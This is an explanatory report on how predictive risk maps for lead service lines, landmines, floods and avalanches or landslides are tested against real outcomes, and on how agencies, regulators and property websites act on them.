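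| After the model's return | Homes the model rated likely | 64% |
| After the model's return | Homes the model rated unlikely | 3% |

A new contractor dropped the model in 2018. WaterWorld's *Lead Pipes and Machine Learning* reports that residents distrusted the model and complained when crews dug up their neighbours' pipes but not their own. WKAR's *Scientific Model Will Help Flint Dig Up Bad Water Pipes* (2019) reports that the city agreed to use it again in February 2019, after an environmental group objected that over 80% of the 2018 digs were at homes with copper pipes.

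Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz (2020), in *Getting the Lead Out*, who built the model, calculate what a low hit rate costs. A replacement cost $5,000 and a dig that found only copper cost $3,000. If r is the hit rate, the cost per line replaced is:

5,000 + (1/r − 1) × 3,000

This comes to about $6,300 at a hit rate of 70% and $22,000 at 15%.

Some decline was to be expected as crews used up the most obvious homes, but the recovery to 64% suggests that this explains only a small part of the drop. The results by voting precinct point the same way. In 2018, the contractor dug most often in five precincts where the model predicted relatively little lead:

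| Precinct | Digs in 2018 | Predicted hit rate | Actual hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 417 | 14% | 0% |
| 10 | 346 | 20% | 3% |
| 48 | 318 | 35% | 35% |
| 22 | 267 | 5% | 0% |
| 9 | 217 | 23% | 5% |

The contractor dug only 74 times in the five precincts with the highest predictions, and nearly all of those digs found a hazardous line. The model therefore ranked precincts well, but it was poorly calibrated at the low end. It predicted about 300 hazardous lines in the five precincts in the table, but crews found about 130. The contractor did not choose homes at random within each precinct, which may explain some of this gap.

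A hit rate measures how efficiently a city is digging but not how many lead pipes remain in the ground. The 3% rate of hazardous lines at homes rated unlikely to have them is more useful for estimating that. If the rate held for 10,000 such homes, about 300 would have hazardous lines.

In the model's original test on 1,606 held-out homes, Abernethy and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 3% and a false-negative rate of 27%. They probably swapped the two labels, because their overall accuracy of 91.6% fits only if the rates are reversed. If so, the model missed only 3% of hazardous lines. But about 77% of the excavated homes had hazardous lines, so roughly one in eight homes that the model classed as safe would still have had one. The held-out homes all came from those the city had already chosen to excavate, so these rates may not have applied to the rest of Flint.

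Flint eventually chose to check every line instead of trusting a model or a sample. According to EGLE, crews removed the last known active lead line on 31 July 2026. Roughly 500 of the removed lines were discovered late in the programme, when the city was completing work under a court settlement.

### The federal rule on pipe inventories

A 2024 rule from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires most American water systems to replace their lead lines within about ten years. It also requires them to check their lists of lines classed as non-lead, using the procedure in EPA (2024).

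The water system first forms a pool of lines it has classed as non-lead but not firmly identified. It leaves out lines installed after lead pipes were banned, lines already seen at two points, and replacements for old lead or galvanised lines. It then draws lines from the pool at random and inspects each at two points, one on each side of the property boundary if ownership is split. Checking both points would catch most of the mixed lines that were common in Flint. If a crew cannot get access to private property it needs to enter, the system draws another line at random, so inaccessible lines go unchecked, as with the locked gates in the road example.

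Pools of fewer than 1,500 lines need checks on 20% of them. Larger pools need between 322 and 384 checks, however large they are. The figure of 384 matches the standard formula for estimating a share to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence:

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² = 384

The formula assumes a share of 50%, which requires the most checks. It suits an opinion poll better than a search for rare lead pipes. If all the checks find no lead, and inspectors overlook nothing, the pool could still contain about this many lead lines:

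| Lines in the pool | Checks required | Lead lines that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 13 |
| 3,000 | 341 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 371 | 80 |
| 60,000 | 384 | 470 |

The rule tests a system's general record-keeping better than it tests any one method. If a city used one set of old records for 2% of its pool, only about eight of the 384 checks would fall on those lines. Even if the records were wrong a tenth of the time, the checks would have a 43% chance of finding no error in them. A stratified sample, with a minimum number of checks for each method, would fix this.

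The checks have no pass mark, so a water system that finds even one lead line has to report it, correct the inventory and work out with the state whether the mistake is isolated. If it is not, the system may have to reclassify other lines as unknown. Most systems have until the end of 2034 to finish these checks.

A more consequential use of random samples is to classify service lines whose material is unknown. EPA (2025) described predictive models as a complement to other ways of identifying pipes. Its newer guidance, *LCRI Service Line Inventories* (2026), encourages water systems to use models, including AI, and treats a plain random sample as a simple model. If every sampled line is non-lead, a system can, with state approval, class all its remaining unknown lines as non-lead. It can also do this separately for neighbourhoods where one builder put up all the houses at about the same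 time, which is a sensible stratum.

The guidance describes an imaginary town whose operator has never seen a lead line in 23 years. The town checks 20% of its lines at random and finds no lead, "confirming that the system has only non-lead service lines". The check doesn't confirm this, because if the town has 1,000 lines, up to 13 could still be lead. The operator's experience makes this less likely, but the lines he saw were not a random sample, since most of them needed repair or maintenance.

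An earlier policy from one of EPA's regional offices, *Lead and Copper Rule Service Line Inventory and Replacement Policy* (2025), uses a random sample with the same confidence level and margin but describes its limits more carefully. The policy, which applies to Wyoming and to tribal lands in the region, states that the sample does not show the material at every building or how far particular areas differ from the average.

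*EPA finalizes lead pipe guidance over enviro objections* (Willson, 2026) reports that environmental activists fear the new guidance offers work-arounds that could delay lead pipe replacement. The rule itself is also in dispute. AP's *Trump administration to stand by tough Biden-era mandates to replace lead pipes* (2026) reports that the EPA is defending it, while the American Water Works Association, which represents utilities, argues that the agency has no authority over pipes on private land. A federal court was due to hear the case on 30 September 2026, according to NRDC's *Groups Head to Court to Defend Lead Pipe Rule* (2026).

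### Why mine clearance demands a full search

A single missed landmine can kill, so a limit of 1% is of little use to people who want to farm the land. *RELand* (Dulce Rubio, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) explains that international standards require a comprehensive inspection of suspected ground before anyone declares it safe. Sampling is more useful after clearance, when inspectors can search part of the ground again to check the deminers' work. If they search a random tenth of a field, they have a 65% chance of finding at least one mine if the deminers missed ten, but only a 10% chance if the deminers missed one.

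Learned risk maps are used earlier, when experts draw on records and interviews with residents to decide which ground to treat as suspect. *RELand* presents a model for this stage in Colombia. *Desk-AId* (2024), which covers the same task, notes that few studies have applied machine learning to it. Missing a hazard at this stage is especially dangerous because ground that nobody suspects may never be searched.

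Dulce Rubio and colleagues took their data from 15 municipalities that had been cleared and declared mine-free. They could therefore treat a cell without mines as a real negative, whereas some earlier studies treated ground with no recorded incident as safe. Only 1.6% of the cells had contained mines or confirmed hazards. The team compared models using spatial cross-validation.

In 2023, the team was running a pilot in two areas of Colombia with a demining charity and an intergovernmental organisation, and reported positive early feedback. Such feedback can show that deminers find the map useful, but measuring how often it misses mined areas would require searching ground it rates as low risk. Each cell is 500 metres square, or 25 hectares, so searching 300 randomly chosen cells would mean covering 75 square kilometres. Searching a small random plot in each cell would take far less work,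 but finding no mines there would be weak evidence that the rest of the cell is clear.

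## Comparing flood models where few floods have been measured

Companies sell flood estimates for nearly every property in the United States. One of them, First Street, gives each property a Flood Factor from 1 to 10, and banks, insurers, government agencies and home buyers use its data. An inspector cannot tell how likely a house is to flood by visiting it, and few properties have a long record of measured floods. Most published checks therefore compare one model with another, or compare a model's estimated total losses with insurance payments.

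### How a property gets a score

First Street's flood model is a physical simulation that uses statistics to estimate extreme rain and river flows. Schubert, Mach and Sanders (2024) tested a version of it in *National-Scale Flood Hazard Data Unfit for Urban Risk Management*. That version started from federal estimates of the heaviest 24-hour rainfall at each return period and river flows estimated by pooling the records of similar rivers. A program called LISFLOOD-FP simulated how the water would spread over a grid of 30-metre cells, and another program simulated tides and storm surge.

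The model calculated depths at single properties by subtracting finer ground heights from the simulated water surface. If the water surface was at 52.4 metres and the ground beside a house was at 52.0 metres, the water there was 40 cm deep. The published depths have cells 3 metres across, but they are less precise than that cell size suggests. The model used the finer heights only after it had calculated the flow, so it could miss a wall or narrow ditch that changes where water goes.

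The Flood Factor summarises a property's flood risk over 30 years, including the expected effects of climate change, according to SmartMLS's *Climate Risk information on Zillow*. Porter (2025) explains in *FEMA's flood maps often miss dangerous flash flood risks, leaving homeowners unprepared* that FEMA's official maps largely leave out flooding from intense rain. Porter works for First Street, but this gap in the maps is well known. A house can therefore have a high Flood Factor and lie outside FEMA's flood zone without either being wrong.

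An owner's experience is usually a poor check on a flood model, because a house with a 1% chance of flooding each year has a 67% chance of staying dry for 40 years.

### Three models of Los Angeles

Schubert and colleagues compared First Street's data with two simulations of their own for Los Angeles County. Like First Street's model, PRIMo calculates flow on a 30-metre grid, but it uses 3-metre terrain during the simulation instead of only afterwards. It also includes levee heights from laser surveys and the county's main channels and culverts. PRIMo-Drain adds 153,280 street drains. The team compared floods with a 1% and a 5% chance of happening each year and counted ground as flooded if the water was more than 30 cm deep.

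The results for the 1% flood were:

| Compared with First Street | PRIMo | PRIMo-Drain |
|---|---|---|
| People exposed in the county (First Street: 495,000) | 425,000 | about 290,000 |
| Typical difference in people exposed, by municipality | 4-fold | 7-fold |
| Typical difference in property value exposed, by municipality | 5-fold | 9-fold |
| Size of First Street's flood zone relative to this model's | 1.9 times | 2.6 times |
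| Overlap of the two flood zones | 24% | 20% |

The overlap is the intersection over union, the score that a referee suggested for the Alaskan avalanche maps. Schubert and colleagues interpret 24% as a one-in-four chance that the models agree on which properties are at risk. This is slightly imprecise, because they measured the overlap on 3-metre cells rather than whole properties. Two maps could show flooding in opposite corners of the same garden and count as disagreeing, although both put the property at risk.

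Part of the mismatch also comes from the size of the zones. If one zone is 1.9 times as large as the other, their overlap cannot exceed 52%, even if the smaller lies entirely inside the larger. Together, the size ratio and the overlap imply that First Street's zone covers about 56% of PRIMo's, while PRIMo's covers only about 29% of First Street's. A planner who trusted PRIMo would therefore find many false alarms and many misses on First Street's map.

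The models differ consistently by location. First Street's flood zone is nearly five times as large as PRIMo-Drain's in the foothills, but a third smaller along the main flood channels. These differences affect who appears to be in danger. In the more detailed models, Black residents are disproportionately exposed to the 1% flood, whereas in First Street's data, White residents are slightly over-represented among those exposed. A city ranking flood projects could spend its money in quite different neighbourhoods depending on which map it used.

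Schubert and colleagues think their models are probably more accurate but accept that they cannot be sure. Better terrain and drainage data are a good reason to expect greater accuracy. But they had checked PRIMo only qualitatively, against other local models and the views of local people. They also tuned the modelled street drains so that most of the water in a 5% flood would stay within the kerbs, as the county's design manual intends. Some real drains may not meet that standard, and PRIMo-Drain would show too little flooding around those that don't.

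### What agreement between models shows

First Street's Jeremy Porter made much the same point in reply, telling Smart Cities Dive that the researchers had compared one model with another and that a third would probably differ from both. He also said they had used a version several years old, though he expected the current one to be only slightly different.

Porter is right that the study cannot show which model is better, but it can show that there are errors. If two yes-or-no maps disagree about 10% of houses, one of them must be wrong at each of those houses, so at least one map is wrong for 5% or more of all houses. A third model that disagreed with both would make the property scores look less dependable.

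First Street also compared both models with past federal claims and found that its own matched them slightly better in the city of Los Angeles. This test uses real losses, which the main study did not, but it is weak. The claims go back only about 40 years, and Los Angeles has not had a very large flood in a long time. Brett Sanders, one of the researchers, pointed out that many Californians with flood insurance live outside flood zones and buy it to cover mud damage. A fair score would also need to account for the size of each flood zone.

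Agreement between models is harder to interpret than disagreement because the models can share a mistake. Two models might each miss 30 of 100 flood-prone houses. If their errors are independent, both will miss about 9 of the same houses. If all the errors come from a shared rainfall estimate that is too low, both will miss the same 30. Two matching "safe" labels are therefore much more reliable when the errors are independent.

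The two Los Angeles models, First Street's and PRIMo, both took their rainfall data from NOAA's Atlas 14 and much of their elevation data from the same national survey. If Atlas 14 understates the heaviest storms, both maps could miss flooding on the same streets. First Street has since moved towards its own rainfall estimates, so a new comparison would be more informative.

PRIMo and PRIMo-Drain typically differ by a factor of about two in their estimates of people exposed in each municipality, while the difference is four to seven in comparisons with First Street. The closer match is expected because the same team built both PRIMo models on the same terrain. Adding street drains changes the results less than changing the whole model does, but this doesn't show that either version is accurate.

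### Loss totals and insurance claims

Insurance payments provide evidence that does not come from another model. Insurers use catastrophe models, which simulate many possible disasters and estimate the damage from each. Dusseau, Zobel and Schwalm (2026), in *Validation and Comparison of U.S. Loss Estimates from Catastrophe Flood Models*, compared the models behind federal flood insurance prices with the programme's claims from 1978 to 2024. They adjusted old claims for inflation and for growth in the amount of insured property, then expressed each result as the average yearly loss per $1,000 of cover:

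| Source | Loss per $1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claims, 1978–2024 | $1.74 |
| Claims, 2000–2024 | $2.37 |
| KatRisk, losses up to the 150-year level | $1.50 |
| Verisk, losses up to the 150-year level | $1.80 |
| Mean of the models, up to the 150-year level | $1.80 |
| Mean of the models, no upper limit | $2.63 |

The paper's headline result is that the mean estimate from three vendors (Verisk, KatRisk and Moody's RMS) came within 4% of historical losses. KatRisk's estimate alone was 14% too low, and RMS has no separate figure because it supplied only coastal losses.

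The match also depends on leaving out losses above the 150-year level. Dusseau and colleagues had a good reason to do this, because the worst year of claims was roughly a 150-year loss. But the limit removes almost a third of the loss the models predict, the part that would come from the worst disasters. Without the limit, the mean is 51% above the claims.

Even a perfect model would rarely come within 4% of the historical average of $2.27 billion a year. Dusseau and colleagues put the standard deviation at about $5.4 billion for both KatRisk and Verisk. If this describes how much losses vary from year to year, an average over 47 years would typically be off by about $0.8 billion, or about a third of the historical average, so a gap of 4% is partly luck. The vendors may also have tuned their models to the same claims.

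First Street did worse in the same study. Its published figures imply that 1.09% of properties flood each year, compared with 0.79% in the claims record. The insured properties should have flooded more often than properties in general, since 57% of the programme's residential policies are in official flood zones and only 4% of all American properties are. Within those zones, First Street's loss rate was about 1.5 times the mean of the other models. Some insured owners never report minor floods, which could explain part of the gap with the claims record but not the gap with the other models.

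This suggests that First Street's national total was too high, but not that every score was. Its loss rate was higher than the other models' in only 17 of the 48 states compared, with very high values in a few places such as Delaware and South Carolina. The figures date from 2020 and 2021.

### Right totals and wrong houses

A total can be correct because errors at different houses cancel. Here is an invented street with three houses:

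| House | True average yearly loss | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the creek | $800 | $100 | $850 |
| On the corner | $100 | $800 | $100 |
| On the hill | $100 | $100 | $50 |
| Total | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Both models would pass a test against total claims, but a warning based on Model A would go to the wrong family. An insurer that covered all three houses would still collect enough money with premiums based on Model A. But if owners could choose whether to buy insurance, the family on the corner might refuse to pay $800 while the family by the creek agreed to pay $100, and the insurer would lose money.

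*Model Risk in Physical Risk Models* (Amornsiripanitch, Biswas and Wylie, 2026) compared First Street's and CoreLogic's flood estimates for about 83 million single-family homes. CoreLogic's estimates of yearly flood loss averaged 0.055% of the cost of rebuilding, and First Street's averaged 0.058%. But the two models' estimates for the same home differed by an average of 0.090%, which is larger than either model's average estimate.

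If the two companies had never predicted a loss for the same house, the average difference would have been 0.113%, the sum of the two averages. The actual difference was about 80% of that, so only about a fifth of each model's total loss overlaps with the other's, house by house.

The two models' flood estimates agreed more when averaged over larger areas, but the correlation rose only from 0.20 for single homes to 0.34 for census tracts and was still only 0.53 for counties. For hurricane wind, it was 0.71 even for single homes, probably because neighbouring houses face similar winds, whereas a metre of height can keep one of them out of a flood. Amornsiripanitch and colleagues matched homes in the two databases by location, and any mismatches would also reduce agreement more for floods than for wind.

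The study contains no observed floods, so it cannot show which company is right about any house. First Street's average in this study is almost the same as CoreLogic's, which complicates the finding that First Street's estimated losses were too high. First Street's estimates may have changed since 2021, or CoreLogic's may be higher than those of KatRisk and Verisk.

### Florida's review of loss models

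Florida is the only US state that regulates flood catastrophe models, according to Dusseau and colleagues. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology reviews models that insurers use to set premiums there. Companies submit a long technical document, which the commission publishes. The document describes how the model simulates floods and how much damage it assumes at each depth of water, and gives estimated loss rates for different kinds of building.

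A professional team with experts in fields such as hydrology, engineering, statistics and software also examines the model at the company's offices. Florida law keeps trade secrets out of the public record, and the commission can discuss them in closed session. Outsiders can therefore read a company's description of its model but cannot rerun the model for a particular house.

Publication still lets outsiders find disagreements that they would otherwise miss. Dusseau and colleagues took the loss rates of three models from their submissions and compared them with the figures for two of the federal programme's vendors in Florida:

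| Model | Florida loss per $1,000 of cover |
|---|---|
| Karen Clark & Company | $0.17 |
| Florida Public Flood Loss Model | $1.81 |
| Aon | $2.20 |
| Verisk | $2.26 |
| KatRisk | $2.75 |

Karen Clark's figure is about 13 times lower than Verisk's, partly because its model assumes less damage at a given depth. In 15 feet of inland flooding, the assumed damage is 57% of a building's value, compared with 72–74% in the other two submissions. This difference is far too small to explain a factor of 13. The model also uses a simpler method for storm surge, which floods connected low ground up to an estimated height without simulating the water's movement. That method often floods too much land, so it does not obviously explain the low losses either.

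Karen Clark's low figure is probably wrong, since four other models gave figures fairly close to each other, and two of those models are in the group whose mean matched national claims. But Dusseau and colleagues could not test it directly against historical losses, and the companies used different sets of properties.

Even models with similar state totals disagreed locally. Aon's loss rates explained only 47% of the variation between ZIP codes in the Florida Public Model's rates, and in some ZIP codes one model's rate was near zero while another's was almost $100. A reviewer who checked only the state total would miss these differences. The commission's review concerns insurance pricing, so it does not cover the scores buyers see on property websites.

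### The removal of scores from Zillow

Zillow, the largest American property website, began showing First Street's climate risk scores in September 2024. In November 2025 it removed them from its listings but kept a link to First Street's site. The change followed complaints from the California Regional Multiple Listing Service, which runs a large database of homes for sale. RISMedia's *Zillow removes climate risk scores* (2025) reports that estate agents had also complained that the scores put buyers off.

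Zillow said it had to follow the varying requirements of listing services and wanted a consistent experience for all users. CRMLS told Real Estate News that its rules had not changed (*Why did Zillow remove climate data from its home listings?*, 2025). CRMLS's chief executive, Art Carter, said that some homes had a very high predicted chance of flooding despite decades without a flood. He had also asked Redfin, Realtor.com and Homes.com to remove the predicted probabilities and flood maps, but he did not object to links or to Flood Factor scores shown without probabilities.

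Carter's objection is much stronger than the usual complaint that a house has never flooded. The Nebraska Attorney General's *State of Nebraska v. First Street Technology, Inc* (2026) quotes him describing whole neighbourhoods that First Street gave a 50% chance of flooding that year, but that had not flooded in 40 to 50 years. If the yearly chance had always been 50%, the probability of 40 dry years at one house would be about one in a trillion. Climate change cannot plausibly explain that gap. Those probabilities were badly wrong unless people had forgotten or failed to record floods there, or First Street counted water too shallow for anyone to notice.

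The compromise that CRMLS proposed is therefore odd. Removing the probability and keeping the score would leave buyers with a warning that is harder to check, because a few dry years can test a stated probability of 50% but not a score of 9 out of 10.

First Street's founder, Matthew Eby, defended the models in Nilsen's *The real estate industry is pressuring Zillow and other sites to nix*. He said the company had given severe or extreme risk ratings to more than 90% of the homes that burned in the 2025 Eaton Fire near Los Angeles, while California's map put only 21% of them in its very high hazard zone. These figures are hit rates, so they mean little without the share of surviving homes that had the same ratings. They also concern wildfire, whereas the complaint was about floods.

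Eby also argued that the pressure came from a slow housing market. Money was at stake. Zillow found that 52% of the homes with a high flood risk that it listed in June 2024 had sold by March 2025, compared with 71% of those with a low risk. The scores may not have caused all of this difference, because insurance costs and visible flood damage also deter buyers. Redfin kept the scores but lets sellers ask it to remove a score they think is wrong.

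Nebraska has since sued First Street, accusing it of presenting speculative estimates as facts and generally refusing to change a score when an owner disputes it. Florida filed a similar suit in October 2026, partly because First Street assigns a major flood risk to some homes that FEMA places in its lowest class (WLRN, *Uthmeier*, 2026). That difference alone does not show that First Street is wrong, since FEMA's maps mostly omit flooding from intense rain. First Street had not responded to WLRN's request for comment.

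### Evidence at individual properties

First Street's *How do I know if my Flood Factor score is accurate?* states that the company has checked its data against historical flood reports and government claims where possible, and advises users to consult qualified professionals. But outside researchers have trouble repeating such checks. CarbonPlan, a non-profit research group, asked nine climate-risk companies for data in 2024, and only two took part, neither of which was First Street.

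No one appears to have independently tested First Street's scores against measured flooding at a representative set of properties since the scores were removed from Zillow. The two large comparisons published in 2026 examined loss totals and differences between models. First Street has also changed its model, which now uses the US Army Corps of Engineers' HEC-RAS program for water flow, according to PVcase's *First Street 2026 Predictive Flood Model* (2026). Older results, good or bad, may therefore not apply to the current scores.

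Individual cases can expose errors but cannot show how common they are. Nebraska's complaint describes a house in Asheville, North Carolina, that had a flood-risk score of 10 out of 10 and stayed dry during Hurricane Helene's record flood in 2024. This is stronger evidence of an error than if the house had stayed dry through decades of ordinary weather, because a house in extreme danger should have been among the first to flood. First Street told the owners that the house was in an area where its model had known limitations and removed the rating.

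Owners' complaints nearly always involve scores that are too high, because owners who want to sell have no reason to dispute a score of 1. A tester who relied on these complaints would find many false alarms and almost no misses.

A large flood would allow a fairer test. *Validation of urban flood inundation modelling with insurance claims* (Gao, 2026) tries one version in Ningbo, China, comparing a simulation of a single rainstorm with insurance records. Researchers could save First Street's scores before a storm, then draw a random sample of houses with high and low scores from the area where the heaviest rain fell. Surveyors would measure how high the water reached at each house, including uninsured houses and those where nobody had complained.

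## What agencies require before they act on a map

Public authorities usually require another step before they act on a risk map, whereas a home buyer can act on a flood score as soon as it appears on a website. What that step involves depends largely on how much time the authority has. A planner can wait months for a geologist to study a plot, but a railway controller may have only minutes to decide whether to slow a train.

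### From a marked slope to a building permit

The Norwegian Water Resources and Energy Directorate (NVE) publishes automated hazard indication maps for avalanches and other slides across Norway. According to NVE, anyone who plans to build inside a marked area must have the site studied for every type of slide in steep terrain, including types for which the map shows no hazard there.

The avalanche map comes from NAKSIN, a physical simulation model developed by the research institute NGI. NGI's *From Vassdalen to NAKSIN* describes a single run that simulated three and a half million avalanches. NGI bases its confidence in the calculations on more than 50 years of full-scale measurements at the Ryggfonn test site. Those measurements are good evidence of how avalanches flow, but weaker evidence that NAKSIN finds the right starting slopes elsewhere.

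The site study has to show that the yearly chance of a damaging slide is below a legal limit. The limit depends on the building, as Direktoratet for byggkvalitet (2023), Norway's building authority, sets out:

| Safety class | Typical building | Limit on yearly chance | Chance over 50 years at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Garage or storehouse | 1 in 100 | 39% |
| S2 | House or small workplace | 1 in 1,000 | 4.9% |
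| S3 | School or nursing home | 1 in 5,000 | 1.0% |

Bergbjørn, Taurisano and colleagues (2025), in *Faresoneutredning skred i bratt terreng*, did such a study for NVE at Mettevoll, a scattered settlement below a mountainside in northern Norway. The national maps marked the area for avalanches, soil slides and debris flows, and part of it for rockfall. Three team members visited on 25 September 2024. They found cliffs likely to release rocks more often than once in 100 years, but no sign that any had reached the houses. Because the cliffs are small and far from the houses, the team estimated without running a simulation that the yearly chance of a damaging rockfall there was below 1 in 5,000.

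The avalanche hazard was real. A resident told the team that an avalanche had nearly hit a house in 1967, and aerial photographs showed forest that avalanches had damaged between 1994 and 2006. The team concluded that four detached houses had a yearly chance of an avalanche above 1 in 100 and that five buildings exceeded the limit for class S2.

The experts' zones use much better evidence than the automated map does, but they are still estimates. The oldest slide on the team's list dates from 1920. Even at a place where slides happen once every 500 years on average, twice as often as the limit for a house allows, the chance of having none in a century is 82%.

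Several parties share responsibility for the result. NVE's *Rapportmal i henhold til veilederen*, a template for these reports, allows only qualified staff to carry out the study. The Mettevoll report names the people who visited the site, the two who wrote the report and the colleague who checked it. The municipality then decides whether to allow building. Langen (2024), in *Dokumentasjonskrav i TEK17*, cites an appeal court ruling that a municipality must assess the flood hazard before granting a permit. NVE's guide to these studies is not legally binding, and a developer can use another recognised method to show that a site is safe (Øygarden, 2024, *Bruk av veiledere fra NVE*).

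Once experts have mapped an area, planners use their zones instead of the automated map, according to NVE. A developer can then build outside the zone, put up protective works or strengthen the building. NVE (2026) advises against relying on strengthening alone where a slide could press on the building with more than about 50 kilopascals (kPa), roughly five tonnes per square metre. It notes that municipalities have no clear legal duty to protect existing buildings, so a study can find that a house is far less safe than the standard for new homes requires without anyone having to act.

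### Frequency and force

Swiss planners also begin with an indication map and then make an expert hazard map, but their zones depend on force as well as frequency. For avalanches, the red zone covers places that avalanches reach at least once in 30 years, or where a 300-year avalanche would exert a pressure of 30 kPa or more on a wall. New houses are generally forbidden there. In the blue zone, avalanches come every 30 to 300 years with less force, and owners can build if they reinforce the house. A specialist firm usually draws the map and cantonal experts review it. The municipality then uses it to draw building zones, which the canton must approve.

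The two systems can treat the same plot differently. If an avalanche of 20 kPa reaches it every 200 years, Swiss rules generally allow a reinforced house. That yearly chance is five times Norway's limit for a house, so a developer there needs protective works or a building that can withstand the avalanche. If the avalanche comes every 500 years, the plot lies outside the Swiss red and blue zones, but the yearly chance still exceeds the Norwegian limit.

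Norway may soon add force to its own rule. Taurisano (2026), in *TEK-talks med Andrea*, proposes counting an avalanche only if its pressure exceeds 5 kPa and a falling rock only if its energy reaches 30 kilojoules. For soil slides, debris flows and slush flows, the threshold would be 5 kPa or a depth of half a metre. The argument starts from the risk of death that other Norwegian industries accept:

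1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000

The yearly chance of a damaging slide, multiplied by the chance that it kills a person inside the building, matches the risk limit that Norway's railway uses for passengers. The result depends on the assumed chance of death. If a slide at the threshold killed three people in ten, the risk would be three times the railway's limit. Taurisano expects the change to remove some needlessly cautious zones, and in January 2026 thought 2028 was the most realistic date for it.

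### Ground that the map leaves unmarked

A staged rule is good at correcting false alarms. According to NVE's 2011 guidance, expert visits usually shrink the automatically marked areas, partly because experts can account for forest and other local conditions (NVE). But a developer whose plot is unmarked may never have to commission a study, so an error that leaves a hazard off the map may go uncorrected.

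In this invented example, 10,000 building plots include 300 that exceed the legal limit:

| | Above the limit | Within the limit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked, so experts study the plot | 270 | 1,730 | 2,000 |
| Unmarked, so nobody does | 30 | 7,970 | 8,000 |

The studies correctly show that 1,730 of the 2,000 marked plots were false alarms. Every dangerous plot the experts found was already marked, so the hit rate appears to be 100%. The true hit rate is 90%, but further studies of marked plots would never reveal this.

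Norway has made such studies much easier to collect. Since January 2025, firms have had to send their flood and slide assessments to NVE within three months of finishing them, including those that rule out a hazard (NVE's *Innmeldingsplikt for naturfareutredninger*, 2026). NVE checks the format but not the content, then publishes them. The assessments should eventually provide good data on false alarms but much less on misses, because most will cover plots that a map had marked and somebody wanted to build on.

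Some unmarked ground is still dangerous. NVE's *Aktsomhetskart for snøskred* (2024) warns that some avalanches run farther than the map shows and that the map leaves out the blast of air that can accompany them. It advises planners to look at past avalanches as well. One version of the map also accounts for forest that holds the snow or slows avalanches. If a landowner fells the trees, ground that was correctly left unmarked can become dangerous within a week, so municipalities that use this version must regulate logging, except for class S1 buildings.

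The data are also worse in some places than in others. Rubensdotter, presenting a new Norwegian map of soil slides and debris flows, points out that the true resolution of the elevation data is often coarser under dense forest, and that heights derived from aerial photographs sometimes contain features that don't exist. Unmarked slopes in those areas would be good places for extra checks.

One remedy is to base the requirement for a study on something other than the modelled hazard. Norway does this for quick clay, a marine clay that can suddenly turn liquid. According to NVE, developers must check for slides anywhere below the highest level the sea reached after the last ice age, even outside the mapped quick-clay zones. Experts end up checking a lot of safe ground, but the rule applies even where earlier mapmakers missed the clay. Taurisano proposes a similar rule that would require a study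 when there are short, steep slopes near a building site.

Municipalities and developers mostly want fewer studies. In the letter *Behov for justering av Tek 17 kapittel 7* (2026), Stad kommune asks the building authority, on behalf of four municipalities in western Norway, to change the slide rules for minor works. Taurisano reports complaints about having to document safety where nobody can see a hazard, and proposes dropping the study for class S1 buildings in existing settlements. This is reasonable for a garage, but it also means fewer visits to places where the map might be wrong.

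Studying randomly chosen unmarked plots would measure the misses directly, but it would be slow. In the example, 300 such studies would find only about one dangerous plot on average, with a 32% chance of finding none.

### Roads that stay open until someone closes them

An agency cannot move an existing road each time a map improves, so it mostly manages the danger by deciding when people may use it. Norway sets slide limits for roads according to how much traffic they carry. These limits assume that vehicles keep moving, and Taurisano notes that the stricter rule for buildings applies where drivers are meant to stop.

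Limits for a route also depend on the length over which the agency counts slides. Norconsult's *Skredfarevurdering* assessed a planned riverside path in Trondheim, where the national maps marked 12 stretches. Norway has no national slide limit for footpaths, so the firm adapted the road standard and proposed a maximum yearly slide probability of 1 in 20 for each 100-metre section. After a site visit, it judged four areas not safe enough. A two-kilometre path that just met this limit everywhere would have about one slide a year, which may be acceptable for walkers who pass in minutes but would not be for a row of houses.

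Closing a route in advance works only if someone can forecast the danger. In *Organisatoriske skredsikringstiltak*, Taurisano, Øygarden and colleagues report good experience with local avalanche forecasts, but consider rockfall almost impossible to forecast, and soil slides very difficult to forecast below regional level. They add that a closure protects people but not buildings, and therefore recommend allowing closures as a safety measure for ski areas, quarries and similar sites, but not for new housing.

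Several municipalities in northern Norway work with NGI, the weather service and the national road authority to forecast avalanches for individual paths above exposed settlements. NVE has paid about half the cost since 2013 because these places have no permanent protection (NVE, 2021). At Mettevoll, after many avalanches and closures, the authorities moved the main road into a tunnel in September 2024.

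Alaska's road agency regularly monitors weather, terrain and snowpack to help it forecast avalanches and decide when to delay traffic. According to Alaska DOT&PF's *Snow Avalanche Programs*, crews who deliberately trigger avalanches usually delay traffic for about 45 minutes at a time, although avalanches have closed the Seward Highway for four days in a row. The agency warns that an avalanche can reach a road before crews have diverted traffic, and says its maps of the Seward Highway show most but not all of the paths that affect the road. Soliman reported on a computer map, separate from the Southeast Alaska simulation, that covers avalanche risk along the state's entire road system. This map might help find the missing paths.

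The agency closed Thane Road near Juneau on a Tuesday evening during the record snowfall of December 2025. It observed several small avalanches in the area overnight and planned to trigger more from helicopters on Thursday, KTOO reports. The small avalanches suggest that the snow was unstable and that the closure was reasonable.

That winter, the city of Juneau replaced the five danger levels in its own warnings with "ready, set, go", where "go" means leaving home at once. The five levels suit skiers better than residents. City staff also stopped testing the snow themselves and now rely on forecasts from the road agency and a regional avalanche centre. This avoids duplicated work but removes a source of independent observations. About 10% of the population had signed up for phone alerts, though the share of households in the avalanche zone would be a more useful figure.

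### Slowing trains after Carmont

On 12 August 2020, heavy rain washed stones out of a drainage trench onto the railway at Carmont in north-east Scotland. A passenger train hit them at 73 mph and derailed, killing three people. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch reported in 2022 that the contractor had not built the drain as designed. Controllers knew that the storm had caused floods and landslips elsewhere, but no written procedure required them to slow the train. The upper part of the drain was also missing from the maintenance database of Network Rail, which runs the track, so nobody inspected it routinely.

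Network Rail now combines regional warnings with evidence from individual slopes. Engineers inspect cuttings and embankments, grade their condition and check the worst ones more often. Forecasters warn of heavy rain, and a system introduced in Scotland after the accident tracks storms as they develop so that controllers can slow trains on the affected sections. Sensors on some slopes detect movement, and local staff can examine a line before trains return to full speed.

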